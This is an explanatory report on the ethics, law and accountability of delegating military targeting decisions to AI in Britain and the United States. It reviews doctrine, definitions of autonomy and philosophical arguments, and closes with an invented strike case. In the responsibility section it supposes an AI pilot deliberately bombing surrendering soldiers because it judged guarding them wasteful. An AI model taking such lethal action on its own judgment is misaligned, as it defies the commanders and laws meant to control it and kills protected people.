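# Delegating Military Decisions to AI in the United Kingdom and the United States: Ethics, Accountability and Strategy

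## Which military decisions can be handed to machines

Delegating a military decision to AI means letting a machine make, or in practice settle, a decision that a person would otherwise make. Armed forces were doing this long before the current interest in AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the Pentagon, recall in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that the United States fielded the Patriot air defence missile and a shipborne gun system in the 1980s, and that both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Britain also operates such a gun, the Phalanx, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022). Software now also sorts drone and satellite images, proposes targets, ranks ways of striking them and guides some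 missiles in flight. Each task takes over a different part of a decision, so an objection to one may not apply to another.

### From a commander's aim to a strike

The targeting cycle is the process a force follows to turn its aims into strikes. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance; staff develop and validate targets; analysts work out which weapons or other means would suit each target; the commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the missions; and staff assess the results, which feed into the next cycle. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), since revised, has nearly the same six phases.

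That slower process is for targets that planners already know about. For targets that appear during the day's operations, there is a faster process, which NATO divides into find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Suppose a surveillance drone films a long vehicle under netting at the edge of a village, thirty metres from a row of houses. The vehicle may be a mobile missile launcher or a crane.

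Software trained to recognise military vehicles can find a target by searching hours of footage. At this stage nobody has decided to attack, but people may never see the vehicles that the software did not flag. To fix the target, staff point more sensors at it and establish what and where it is. Software can combine radar, intercepted radio traffic and imagery into an identification with a confidence score. Sensors then track the vehicle and the civilians around it, whose daily movements officers call the pattern of life.

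Most of the deliberation happens in the step NATO calls "target". Staff check the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force), estimate the damage to nearby houses and pick a weapon. A commander who holds "target engagement authority" then gives or withholds final approval. Software can make recommendations at every point, such as which vehicle to strike first, whether to use a smaller bomb and when to attack. It could also approve strikes, because nothing technical stops a force from programming a rule such as "strike if confidence exceeds 95 per cent and the model predicts no more than one civilian death".

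The next step is firing. A missile may fly to coordinates that a person chose, or it may search an area and pick out the vehicle itself. Software can then compare images from before and after the strike and recommend a second one, which restarts the process. A force can automate any one of these jobs and leave the others to people.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Before anyone fires, the law of armed conflict sets three tests that matter most here.

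Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Whether a vehicle under netting is a launcher or a crane is a question of fact, which better sensors help to answer. Some classifications take more than sensors. A power grid may serve both soldiers and civilians, and NATO's members differ over what counts as a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Deciding how much doubt to accept is harder still. If the software's scores are well calibrated, about one in ten vehicles scored at 90 per cent is not a launcher, and sensors cannot determine whether that error rate is tolerable. The allies also disagreed in 2021 about how to treat doubtful cases. NATO's text presumes that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action, but the United States entered a reservation, arguing that such a legal presumption could demand more certainty than combat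 allows.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Applying this rule requires factual estimates of how many people in the houses would probably die and how much losing the launcher would weaken the enemy. Deciding whether the losses would be excessive is a value judgment, because lives and launchers have no common unit. For the first estimate, NATO uses an American method in which certified analysts model the weapon, the manner and time of attack, and the distance to civilian buildings. Under the doctrine, this method is meant "to aid and not replace the judgement of the commander", who must still consider whether the harm would be excessive even when the estimate falls within an approved level.

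Precautions in attack require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the strike if a suspected launcher turns out to be a crane. Which options are available, such as a smaller warhead or an hour when the street is empty, is a question of fact. Software can find that hour, but someone has to decide how long to wait for it when the launcher might drive off or fire. That is a question of value, and an engineer who sets the waiting time in advance is answering it for villages that nobody has yet seen.

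### Weapons that choose and software that advises

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A homing missile that an officer fires at a particular vehicle is therefore semi-autonomous. If the officer can instead set the missile to search a valley for any launcher of a given model, it has an autonomous mode.

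Some existing weapons are close to this line. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, operators of Britain's Dual Mode Brimstone missile can program it to search a set area and use its own sensor data to identify, track and strike vehicles there. Under the Pentagon's definition, the missile would seem to be autonomous unless somebody had already selected the vehicles. The Bumblebee drone in Ukraine does not meet that definition. A person selects the target and the drone then carries out the rest of the attack alone, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (March 2026).

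A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees; developers now train them on large bodies of data. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish the decision to begin an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon. Decision-support systems belong to the targeting process, and Horowitz and Kahn insist that they are not weapons. Directive 3000.09 likewise excludes any system that is not a weapon system.

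That boundary makes sense in law and engineering, but it is a poor guide to who is deciding. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology observed in 2022 that unarmed software may play a key role in identifying targets and so raise many of the same ethical issues as an armed system. In the earlier example, the commander with the launcher sees a vehicle on the screen, along with a score of 94 per cent, a recommended bomb, a prediction of one civilian death and a ninety-second countdown, and presses "approve". Formally, the commander has made the decision. But if the commander would have approved whatever the software showed, because there was no time to look at the footage and no second source to check the score against, then in practice the software made it. The software may also have narrowed the decision beforehand by leaving other vehicles and other options off the screen.

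Commanders have always relied on work they cannot check, and a general in 1944 did not recheck the aerial photographs himself, so reliance alone doesn't amount to delegation. Whether a decision has been delegated depends on whether the person approving it could have reached a different answer. That requires time, some evidence besides the machine's output, enough understanding of the system to know where it fails, and real freedom to refuse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can make the approval ineffective even when all these conditions are met. Wood and colleagues list it among the standing objections to decision-support systems, alongside the effects of how a system frames the choice. After an interview with Horowitz in March 2026, the journalist Jordan Schneider argued in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the real risk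 lay less in killer drones than in "generals over-trusting their dashboards".

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe a person's role in relation to a "loop". A person is *in* the loop if each action needs their approval, *on* the loop if they can watch the system and stop it, and *out* of the loop if they have no part in it once the system is running.

The Phalanx shows how one weapon can move between these positions. Horowitz told Schneider that when too many missiles approach for the crew to handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. The operator is then on the loop rather than in it, and how much that supervision is worth depends on how many seconds the operator has to object. With the older radar-homing missile, a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which flies some distance before it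 turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it unsupervised. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it afterwards, and cannot intervene if the radar turns out to be on a school roof.

"A human is in the loop" means little unless the speaker specifies which decision the human makes and when. Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, for a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and raises the possibility that future war will require completely autonomous ones. Asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement and the revision can both be true if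 the official was describing only the present, or if few enough decisions count as "critical".

### The dispute over definitions

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the British government to adopt two categories of autonomous weapon. A "fully" autonomous system, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target "with lethal force" without further action by the operator. A "partially" autonomous system makes some of the decisions, to varying degrees, in critical functions from identifying a target to engaging it. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the government declined to adopt any definition because it feared that campaigners for a ban would use one as a starting point.

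The committee's first category is close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but its second differs from the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category. The Pentagon's category depends on who selected the target, while the committee's depends on how much of the work the machine does, and so includes almost any modern guided weapon. The Pentagon also counts a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself as autonomous, because its directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force. The committee's definition includes the words "with lethal force", which makes it unclear whether the gun qualifies. Britain's defence laboratory defines autonomy as using AI to determine a course of action, including in situations that nobody programmed, so an old Phalanx gun running on fixed rules seems to be automated rather than autonomous.

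Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had dropped "human" from "human operator" when it rewrote its 2012 directive, but the meaning hardly changed because the new text defines an operator as a person. The wording that a United Nations expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 may matter more. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the human operating it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), had called the draft characterization workable and warned against narrowing it. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that "operating together" is looser than "functionally integrated", the phrase used in earlier drafts. The earlier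 phrase excluded things like a weather station that helps a missile battery but that the battery can do without. Read literally, the new one could include sensors and analytical software merely because they are capable of supplying data to an autonomous weapon. The group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, the program that flagged the vehicle by the village could count as part of a weapon, and the definition would no longer separate weapons from software that only advises.

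Horowitz and Kahn prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous. They add that this year's rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic arose partly from two different meanings of "autonomous weapon". A spectrum of autonomy describes the hardware better, but rules need a cut-off, and the Pentagon's directive uses one to decide which weapons require senior approval.

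Wood and colleagues make a similar complaint about the word "AI". Militaries apply it to face-matching software, platforms that merge satellite, radar and social media data, drone swarms and logistics programs, and a criticism of one may not apply to another. In the launcher case, an image classifier may mistake a crane for a launcher, a damage model may rely on an old count of residents, and a language model may write a fluent briefing that omits the analyst's doubts. Telling the force that "AI is unreliable" does not help it with any of these problems. The argument is persuasive as a demand for precision, but it has a limit, which Wood and colleagues partly concede. They set aside the context of use, which they think usually matters more than the system in judging whether a use is permissible. Some worries also apply across systems, such as automation bias, a human tendency that can persist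 when people switch from one system to another.

### Who decides in each country

In the United States, the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, sets policy. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Commanders approve targets with advice from military lawyers. Congress can legislate through the annual defence authorisation act, and the Senate's 2026 draft has dozens of pages on autonomous weapons and AI.

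In Britain, the Ministry of Defence sets policy and assigns responsibility through the chain of command and rules of engagement. Parliament scrutinises its work, and the UK Government has promised Parliament "suitable information" on classified programmes. When Britain or the United States fights under NATO command, the alliance's council approves the categories of target, but each government can withhold its forces from a particular strike.

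## Moral arguments for and against letting a machine decide to kill

A government can have the legal authority to hand a decision to a machine and still be wrong to do so. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether machines can pick targets as lawfully as people do and whether, even if they can, they should hold the power of life and death. Better sensors and software might one day settle the first question, but they could not settle the second.

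### Machines without fear or anger

The best-known argument for delegation comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), reasoned roughly like this:

1. Soldiers often break the law of armed conflict, and fear, anger and the wish for revenge are among the causes.
2. Engineers can build armed machines that have none of these feelings, see better than soldiers and have no need to protect themselves.
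3. Such machines could therefore come to obey the law better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.
4. Fewer civilians would then die, so the machines are worth developing.

The most persuasive part of the case for letting machines decide is that they don't need to protect themselves. A soldier who sees someone in a doorway holding a long object risks death by waiting to find out what it is. A robot can wait until somebody shoots at it, because its commander can accept losing it.

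Arkin based the first premise on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About a tenth admitted mistreating noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Some 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. These figures mostly concern attitudes and conduct short of killing. The tenth includes anyone who had needlessly damaged property or had hit or kicked someone. Civilian deaths may have other causes. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) cites research attributing close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification. Removing anger would not prevent all of those mistakes, though better sensors might prevent some.

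Removing feeling also has a drawback. Arkin repeats a finding from the Second World War that only 15 per cent of the men in one set of US Army interviews had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure, but if it is even roughly right, feeling prevents a good deal of killing. Lukas Filler makes a related objection in a chapter for an American defence institute. Filler writes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that the argument for morally superior machines "mistakes consistency for morality", because a machine that never seeks revenge cannot recognise mercy either.

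Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes revenge and recklessness, but also punishing a population, forcing it to comply and gaining a strategic advantage. The last three are often policies set from above, which troops sometimes refuse to carry out. A machine would refuse only if somebody had built in limits that the commander could not remove.

### The duty to spare soldiers and civilians

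If a machine did prove more accurate, the duty to take precautions in attack would seem to oblige a commander who had one to use it. Filler, who opposes surrendering judgment to software, agrees with much of this. He argues that a commander who knowingly chooses a less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". Erich Riesen concluded in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants a ban, because their objections must outweigh strong moral reasons for the technology, even leaving aside cost and military advantage.

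The duty to one's own troops has a separate basis. The philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed in 2010 that anyone who orders another person to achieve something good should, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to lethal risk that doesn't help achieve it. On this view, sending a soldier to do a job that a machine could do needs a justification.

This second duty is a reason to take soldiers off the battlefield, but not necessarily to let a machine decide when to fire. A remotely piloted drone also keeps the soldier out of danger, and it leaves that decision to a person. Autonomy protects troops further only where remote control fails or is too slow. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) gives some plausible cases, such as submarines that must keep radio silence, satellite links that an enemy would attack early in a war, and air combat that is too fast for human reactions.

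### What would have to be measured

Arkin wrote in 2010 that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed. To show that it had, researchers would need to compare people and machines on the same missions, since a machine's good record over open sea doesn't show how it would perform in a village. Heyns suggests a kind of Turing test, in which experts examine the results of attacks and try to tell which ones a machine directed. The experts would have to count attacks on people who were wounded or surrendering as well as on civilians. The test would also need to include enemies trying to fool the machine, because a classifier that does well on ordinary trucks may do badly once an enemy learns to disguise a launcher.

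Software that can spot a launcher can also alert a person to it. The machine therefore has to make better decisions than a person who already has its advice, rather than a soldier working alone.

A machine that makes errors less often than a soldier could still kill more people wrongly. In *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), John Danaher imagines a soldier who picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time and a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 attacks each, the soldier makes 20 errors and the machine 5. But if machine attacks are cheap and risk no friendly lives, commanders may order more of them, and at 500 attacks the machine makes 25 errors. A machine's errors may also come in clusters, because a fault in shared software can affect every weapon that runs it on the same day, whereas one soldier's panic affects one patrol.

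Scholars disagree about how well a machine must perform before it may decide to kill. Arkin asks only that it outperform human soldiers. Heyns thinks the average soldier is too low a standard, partly because the people who judge a soldier's mistakes are usually other soldiers, who sympathise. Sparrow argues that no deliberate or negligent attack on civilians is acceptable, so a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by pointing out that others kill three.

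Sparrow is right that nobody may excuse negligence by pointing to worse negligence. But a commander choosing between a patrol and a machine is in a different position, because both will make some mistakes even when nobody is negligent. It would be strange to ignore the expected number of civilian deaths when making that choice. Sparrow argues more convincingly that only someone who already believes outcomes are all that matter can treat that number as the only consideration.

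### Objections that better machines would answer

Many objections to autonomous weapons are about what machines get wrong, and Sparrow collects several. A machine targeting armed men has to distinguish an assault rifle from a folded umbrella. It also has to account for the fact that in some places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and that an old tank may be standing in a playground. A wounded, unconscious soldier can look much like one lying in ambush.

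Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack outside programmed legal limits. Sparrow replies that the governor would need to understand the situation as well as a person does to apply those limits. Having the machine refer hard cases to a human does not solve this, because the machine would first have to recognise which cases are hard.

Better machine perception would weaken these objections, which are already weaker in some settings than in others. Submarines rarely carry civilians, and tanks have a distinctive shape and heat signature. Sparrow concludes that machines might distinguish targets reliably at sea, in the air or against armour within a defined area, but not when fighting insurgents in a city for the foreseeable future. In a later article Arkin also limited the proposal to specialised missions, but his examples include clearing rooms and countering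 snipers, where Sparrow's doubts are greatest.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to find an objection that no engineering could remove. They argue that a machine can exercise moral judgment only if somebody can write that judgment down as rules. Nobody can, they say, because any set of rules will meet cases where following it is plainly wrong, so machines cannot exercise moral judgment. Danaher disputes the first premise because programmers can have a machine infer patterns from many examples without writing out the principles, and most advanced AI now works this way. Whether the result would count as moral judgment is still open, but the argument from rules does not rule it out.

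### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, October 2026), a soldier's account, gives a more concrete idea of what human judgment is worth. Ramos describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, the force had taken casualties and climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly cost him his sight.

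Nobody in this account acted out of hatred or ignored a rule. The failure was a misidentification, made even though every source agreed, but the sources may not have been independent. People who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to assume that any movement is the enemy, which is the kind of error Arkin hoped machines would avoid. Ramos concedes that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome.

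Ramos nevertheless opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. A figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, and he argues that soldiers read intent and context while a computer only matches patterns. He may well be right, but the shooting in Khowst is not an example of this. It is better evidence for software that warns a commander than for the reliability of the commander's judgment. It also doesn't support letting software fire, since a machine given the same intercepts and reports might have fired sooner. The account does show a human contribution after the shooting, when Ramos immediately told his own commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. The responsibility gap is the problem of whether anyone could say the same after a machine's mistake.

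### Dignity

Some critics would object even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, defended a duty not to delegate to a machine the authority to start using lethal force. Asaro finds a requirement for human judgment implicit in the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. Heyns adds the rights to life and dignity. Their combined argument runs:

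1. Killing a person is permissible only if a human being has deliberated and judged that it is justified.
2. When a fully autonomous weapon chooses its target, no human being has made that judgment about the person it kills.
3. The killing is therefore arbitrary and treats the person as an object, even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

Heyns compares an autonomous weapon to a mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies object to laws that require a death sentence for everyone who meets certain criteria, because no judge considers the particular case. A programmer who sets the conditions for an attack likewise decides in advance, and in the abstract, that certain people will die. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points.

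An obvious reply to the dignity objection is that soldiers have long killed people they knew nothing about. Sparrow gives the example of an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away and has no idea who is there. A mine kills whoever treads on it. If those killings can be compatible with respect for the victim, it is hard to see why killing by an autonomous weapon cannot be. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had trouble explaining why it matters morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. A defender of the dignity objection can consistently condemn mines and some long-range missiles too, but the objection then applies to much of modern war, not only to autonomous weapons.

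The comparison with the death penalty is also imperfect. A judge has a prisoner in custody and can choose another sentence, whereas a gunner may lawfully shell a trench knowing only that enemy soldiers are in it. Heyns accepts that the law of armed conflict does not require killing to be a last resort.

Heyns also makes a more important concession. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, but not necessarily before every release of force. An officer who sends a missile to search one empty valley for launchers during the next hour has surely deliberated, but an officer who releases hundreds of them over a province for a month has hardly considered anyone in particular. The dispute is then about how specific the human decision must be, which the dignity argument does not settle exactly. In *War criminality* (2022), the campaign group Article 36 proposes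 a simpler rule. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, as opposed to military vehicles, along with any that people cannot meaningfully control. This should reduce mistakes, since vehicles are easier to recognise, but it does less for dignity, because an attack on a tank can still kill its crew.

Sparrow's own defence of the objection is more modest. He argues that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Armies treat mutilating a dead enemy as a crime, for example, because it expresses contempt, even though the victim does not suffer. Sparrow cites a survey showing strong public hostility to robots that kill as evidence that sending one expresses a similar contempt. He thinks this is enough to support a treaty, but admits that the case is weaker than critics would like. The weakness is that conventions change, so if people became used to these weapons,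 the same reasoning would give them less and less cause to object.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument does not depend on whether anyone can write morality down as rules. According to just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of armed conflict, people should fight with the right intentions. They argue that a machine cannot act for moral reasons, because it has no beliefs or attitudes about what counts as a reason, so letting it choose whom to kill is wrong in some way even when it chooses correctly. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule but is unmoved by the moral reasons for doing so. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy.

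A shell has no reasons either, and nobody objects to it on that ground. Filler explains this by arguing that intent has always belonged to the people who authorise force, and still does when the weapon contains an algorithm. Purves and his co-authors can answer that a shell does not choose its victim. But they accept an awkward implication of this view, which is that a mine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to a moral objection that an ordinary mine escapes, because only the smarter mine chooses. They add that its ability to tell them apart could outweigh the objection.

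Real soldiers also act for bad reasons. Young (2022) argues in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Someone who thinks good motives have value in themselves need not agree. Still, Purves and his co-authors do not claim that their objection justifies an absolute ban, and they allow that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it, although the objection would remain.

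### The erosion of restraint

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz focus more on the organisation around the machine than on the machine itself. They start from the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how ordinary people come to take part in mass violence. Authorisation lets people leave the moral decision to someone else, routine breaks the work into steps that raise no moral questions, and dehumanisation makes victims seem undeserving of moral concern. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. Operators defer to a system that seems to have more information than they do, designers and crews each handle a small technical task, and the target appears as a classification with a score. If restraint depends on somebody stopping to ask whether an attack is right, a faster process split into smaller tasks gives people fewer chances to ask.

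Their evidence is historical. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the "body count", which rewarded units for killing and for counting doubtful cases as enemies. Officials first justified drone strikes against terrorists by saying that the targets were confirmed and high-level, but standards fell as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

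The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller and the ethicist Deane Baker reply that people still make the decision to kill, since the weapon only follows the rules they gave it. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, because developers train these systems on data and cannot foresee everything the systems will do. Schwarz and Renic continued the exchange with Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), part of a journal symposium.

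A more damaging reply is that people did the killing in all of their historical cases. Vietnam shows that a bad performance target set by leaders can corrupt an army that keeps its records on paper, but not that software makes this worse. Leaders could in principle reward a system for sparing civilians. The evidence from drones is also mixed. Filler points out that long surveillance often leaves operators feeling close to the people they watch, and that some suffer lasting moral distress.

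The argument remains important because greater accuracy would not answer it and might make the problem worse, since crews who almost never find an error have little reason to keep checking. It also applies to software that only advises, while the dignity argument largely does not if a person really does decide. Schwarz, in *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025), applies it to the £1 billion "digital targeting web" proposed in Britain's strategic defence review, which would connect sensors to weapons and could leave soldiers minutes or seconds to judge a target. A force could test the claim by recording how often its officers reject a recommended strike. If rejections fell over the years while the proportion of bad recommendations stayed the same, that would support Renic and Schwarz's claim much better than an analogy with Vietnam does.

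## Who is responsible when a machine contributes to a wrongful death

After the mistaken shooting in Khowst, the platoon leader could truthfully tell a superior officer that the decision had been his. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could truthfully claim responsibility in this way, and called the problem a responsibility gap. Engineers design such a machine to adapt to its surroundings, so they cannot fully predict what it will do. Matthias reasoned that people are responsible only for what they control, and that because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions", nobody is responsible when it does harm. Himmelreich (2019) quotes that line in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* in order to dispute it.

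*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to war. Sparrow holds that an army can fight justly only if somebody is answerable for the people it kills. He argues that enemies deserve at least that much respect, and that nobody could prosecute war crimes otherwise. He then imagines a sophisticated AI flying an aircraft and deliberately bombing soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the pilot is an AI.

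The programmer deserves blame if careless work caused the attack. But if the makers warned the buyer that the machine sometimes picks the wrong target, whoever sends it into battle has accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

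The commander looks like a better candidate, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts that comparison for existing weapons, but argues that it no longer holds once a machine really chooses its own targets. Orders then influence what the machine does without determining it, so the officer would be punished for a decision they did not control.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, so that they would owe it amends if it turned out to be innocent. But such a machine would be a person, and sending it to be destroyed would be no better than sending a soldier to die.

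Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to be blamed for them. An army that uses such weapons is therefore unfair either to its victims, if it holds nobody responsible, or to the officer it blames for decisions outside the officer's control. Sparrow adds that a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. If a fighter pilot destroys a friendly aircraft because software displayed it as hostile, it is not obvious that the pilot is to blame.

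### Four replies to the argument

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) argues that a weapon either is a moral agent or is not, with no middle ground. If it is, it bears its own share of responsibility, and its owners must also consider its rights. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who built and used it, according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. This is a good answer to the idea that a machine can take blame that would otherwise fall on people. It is less help when sixty people each contributed a little, because a court could know that they share responsibility and still not know whom to charge.

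Robillard's reply also ignores the child soldier, who seems to be exactly the halfway agent he says cannot exist. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) discuss the children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in northern Uganda. They hold that Joseph Kony, who led the group, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a lethal task to someone who is nearly but not quite competent is at best negligence. By the same reasoning, the near-autonomy of a weapon does not excuse the senior officers and politicians who deploy it.

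Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap in responsibility, which they explain by comparing a weapon to a bridge. Engineers must build the bridge to withstand certain loads and temperatures, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If it falls because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is to blame. If it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to make it strong enough was better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level, and a weapon would have one too. Regulators would be to blame for failing to set and enforce it, engineers for failing to meet it, and commanders for using the weapon outside its stated limits. If everyone did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be blameworthy, though somebody might still owe compensation.

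An obvious objection is that this moves risk from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller reply with an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. A policy removes the risk for half of them and cuts it to 1 in a million for the rest, which leaves ten expected deaths. Everyone is safer, though some benefit more than others. They think robots are permissible on the same terms, if civilians face less risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force and that risk is as low as the technology allows. Given Danaher's point about cheap attacks, a lower error rate per strike would not be enough to meet the first condition.

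Himmelreich challenges the premise about control. He accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is some order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave it and would not occur otherwise. By this test, the officer who launches Sparrow's aircraft does not control whether it bombs that particular column, but does control whether there is any risk of such a bombing, because there would be none without the launch. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to ground responsibility in part. He sets aside what the commander knew, and his argument covers only commanders who were free not to use the weapon. An officer whose superiors had supplied no other weapon would have a better excuse.

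The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) are less confident that a commander can fairly be held responsible for a weapon's unpredictable behaviour. They propose a "moral gambit", in which people who design, develop or use these weapons accept responsibility beforehand for whatever happens, including what they could not foresee. The choice has to be voluntary and well informed, because an army that assigned the responsibility to whoever held a certain post would be appointing scapegoats. The gambit would make someone responsible for the deaths that Simpson and Müller regard as nobody's fault. But Taddeo and Blanchard think it is permissible only for weapons meant not to kill. For lethal weapons the responsibility gap remains, and they treat it as a reason not to use them.

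Sparrow's argument is strongest for machines that form their own aims, which the targeting software described so far does not do. For such software, Robillard and Himmelreich make a good case that some person is nearly always responsible. The harder problem is that, in practice, many people may each be slightly at fault, while legal responsibility usually depends on one person being seriously at fault.

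### A strike on a bakery

Consider an invented case. A militia once stored ammunition in a warehouse. It left fourteen months ago, and a bakery moved in. The officer in charge of the target database never ordered new imagery, so the building is still listed as a depot. A vendor's model ranks the 300 buildings on the list and scores this one at 91 per cent. The commander wants all 300 reviewed in two hours by a single analyst, which allows 24 seconds for each. The analyst approves the warehouse after 19 seconds, and a missile kills eleven bakers. (The real strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has its own disputed facts.)

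### War crimes

Britain is a party to the International Criminal Court and the United States is not. The court can still try Americans for crimes committed on a member state's territory, although Washington rejects its jurisdiction over them. The court takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to act.

Under the court's statute, the relevant crimes are intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The analyst thought the bakery was a depot and so did not intend to attack civilians. The database officer was careless, but carelessness is not enough for either crime. The vendor's engineers may never have heard of the building, in which case they also lacked the required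 intent and knowledge.

Some tribunals have set a lower standard. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that recklessness could make an attack on civilians "wilful", though negligence could not. An analyst who saw flour lorries in the image and approved anyway might meet that standard, but one who saw nothing odd in 19 seconds probably would not.

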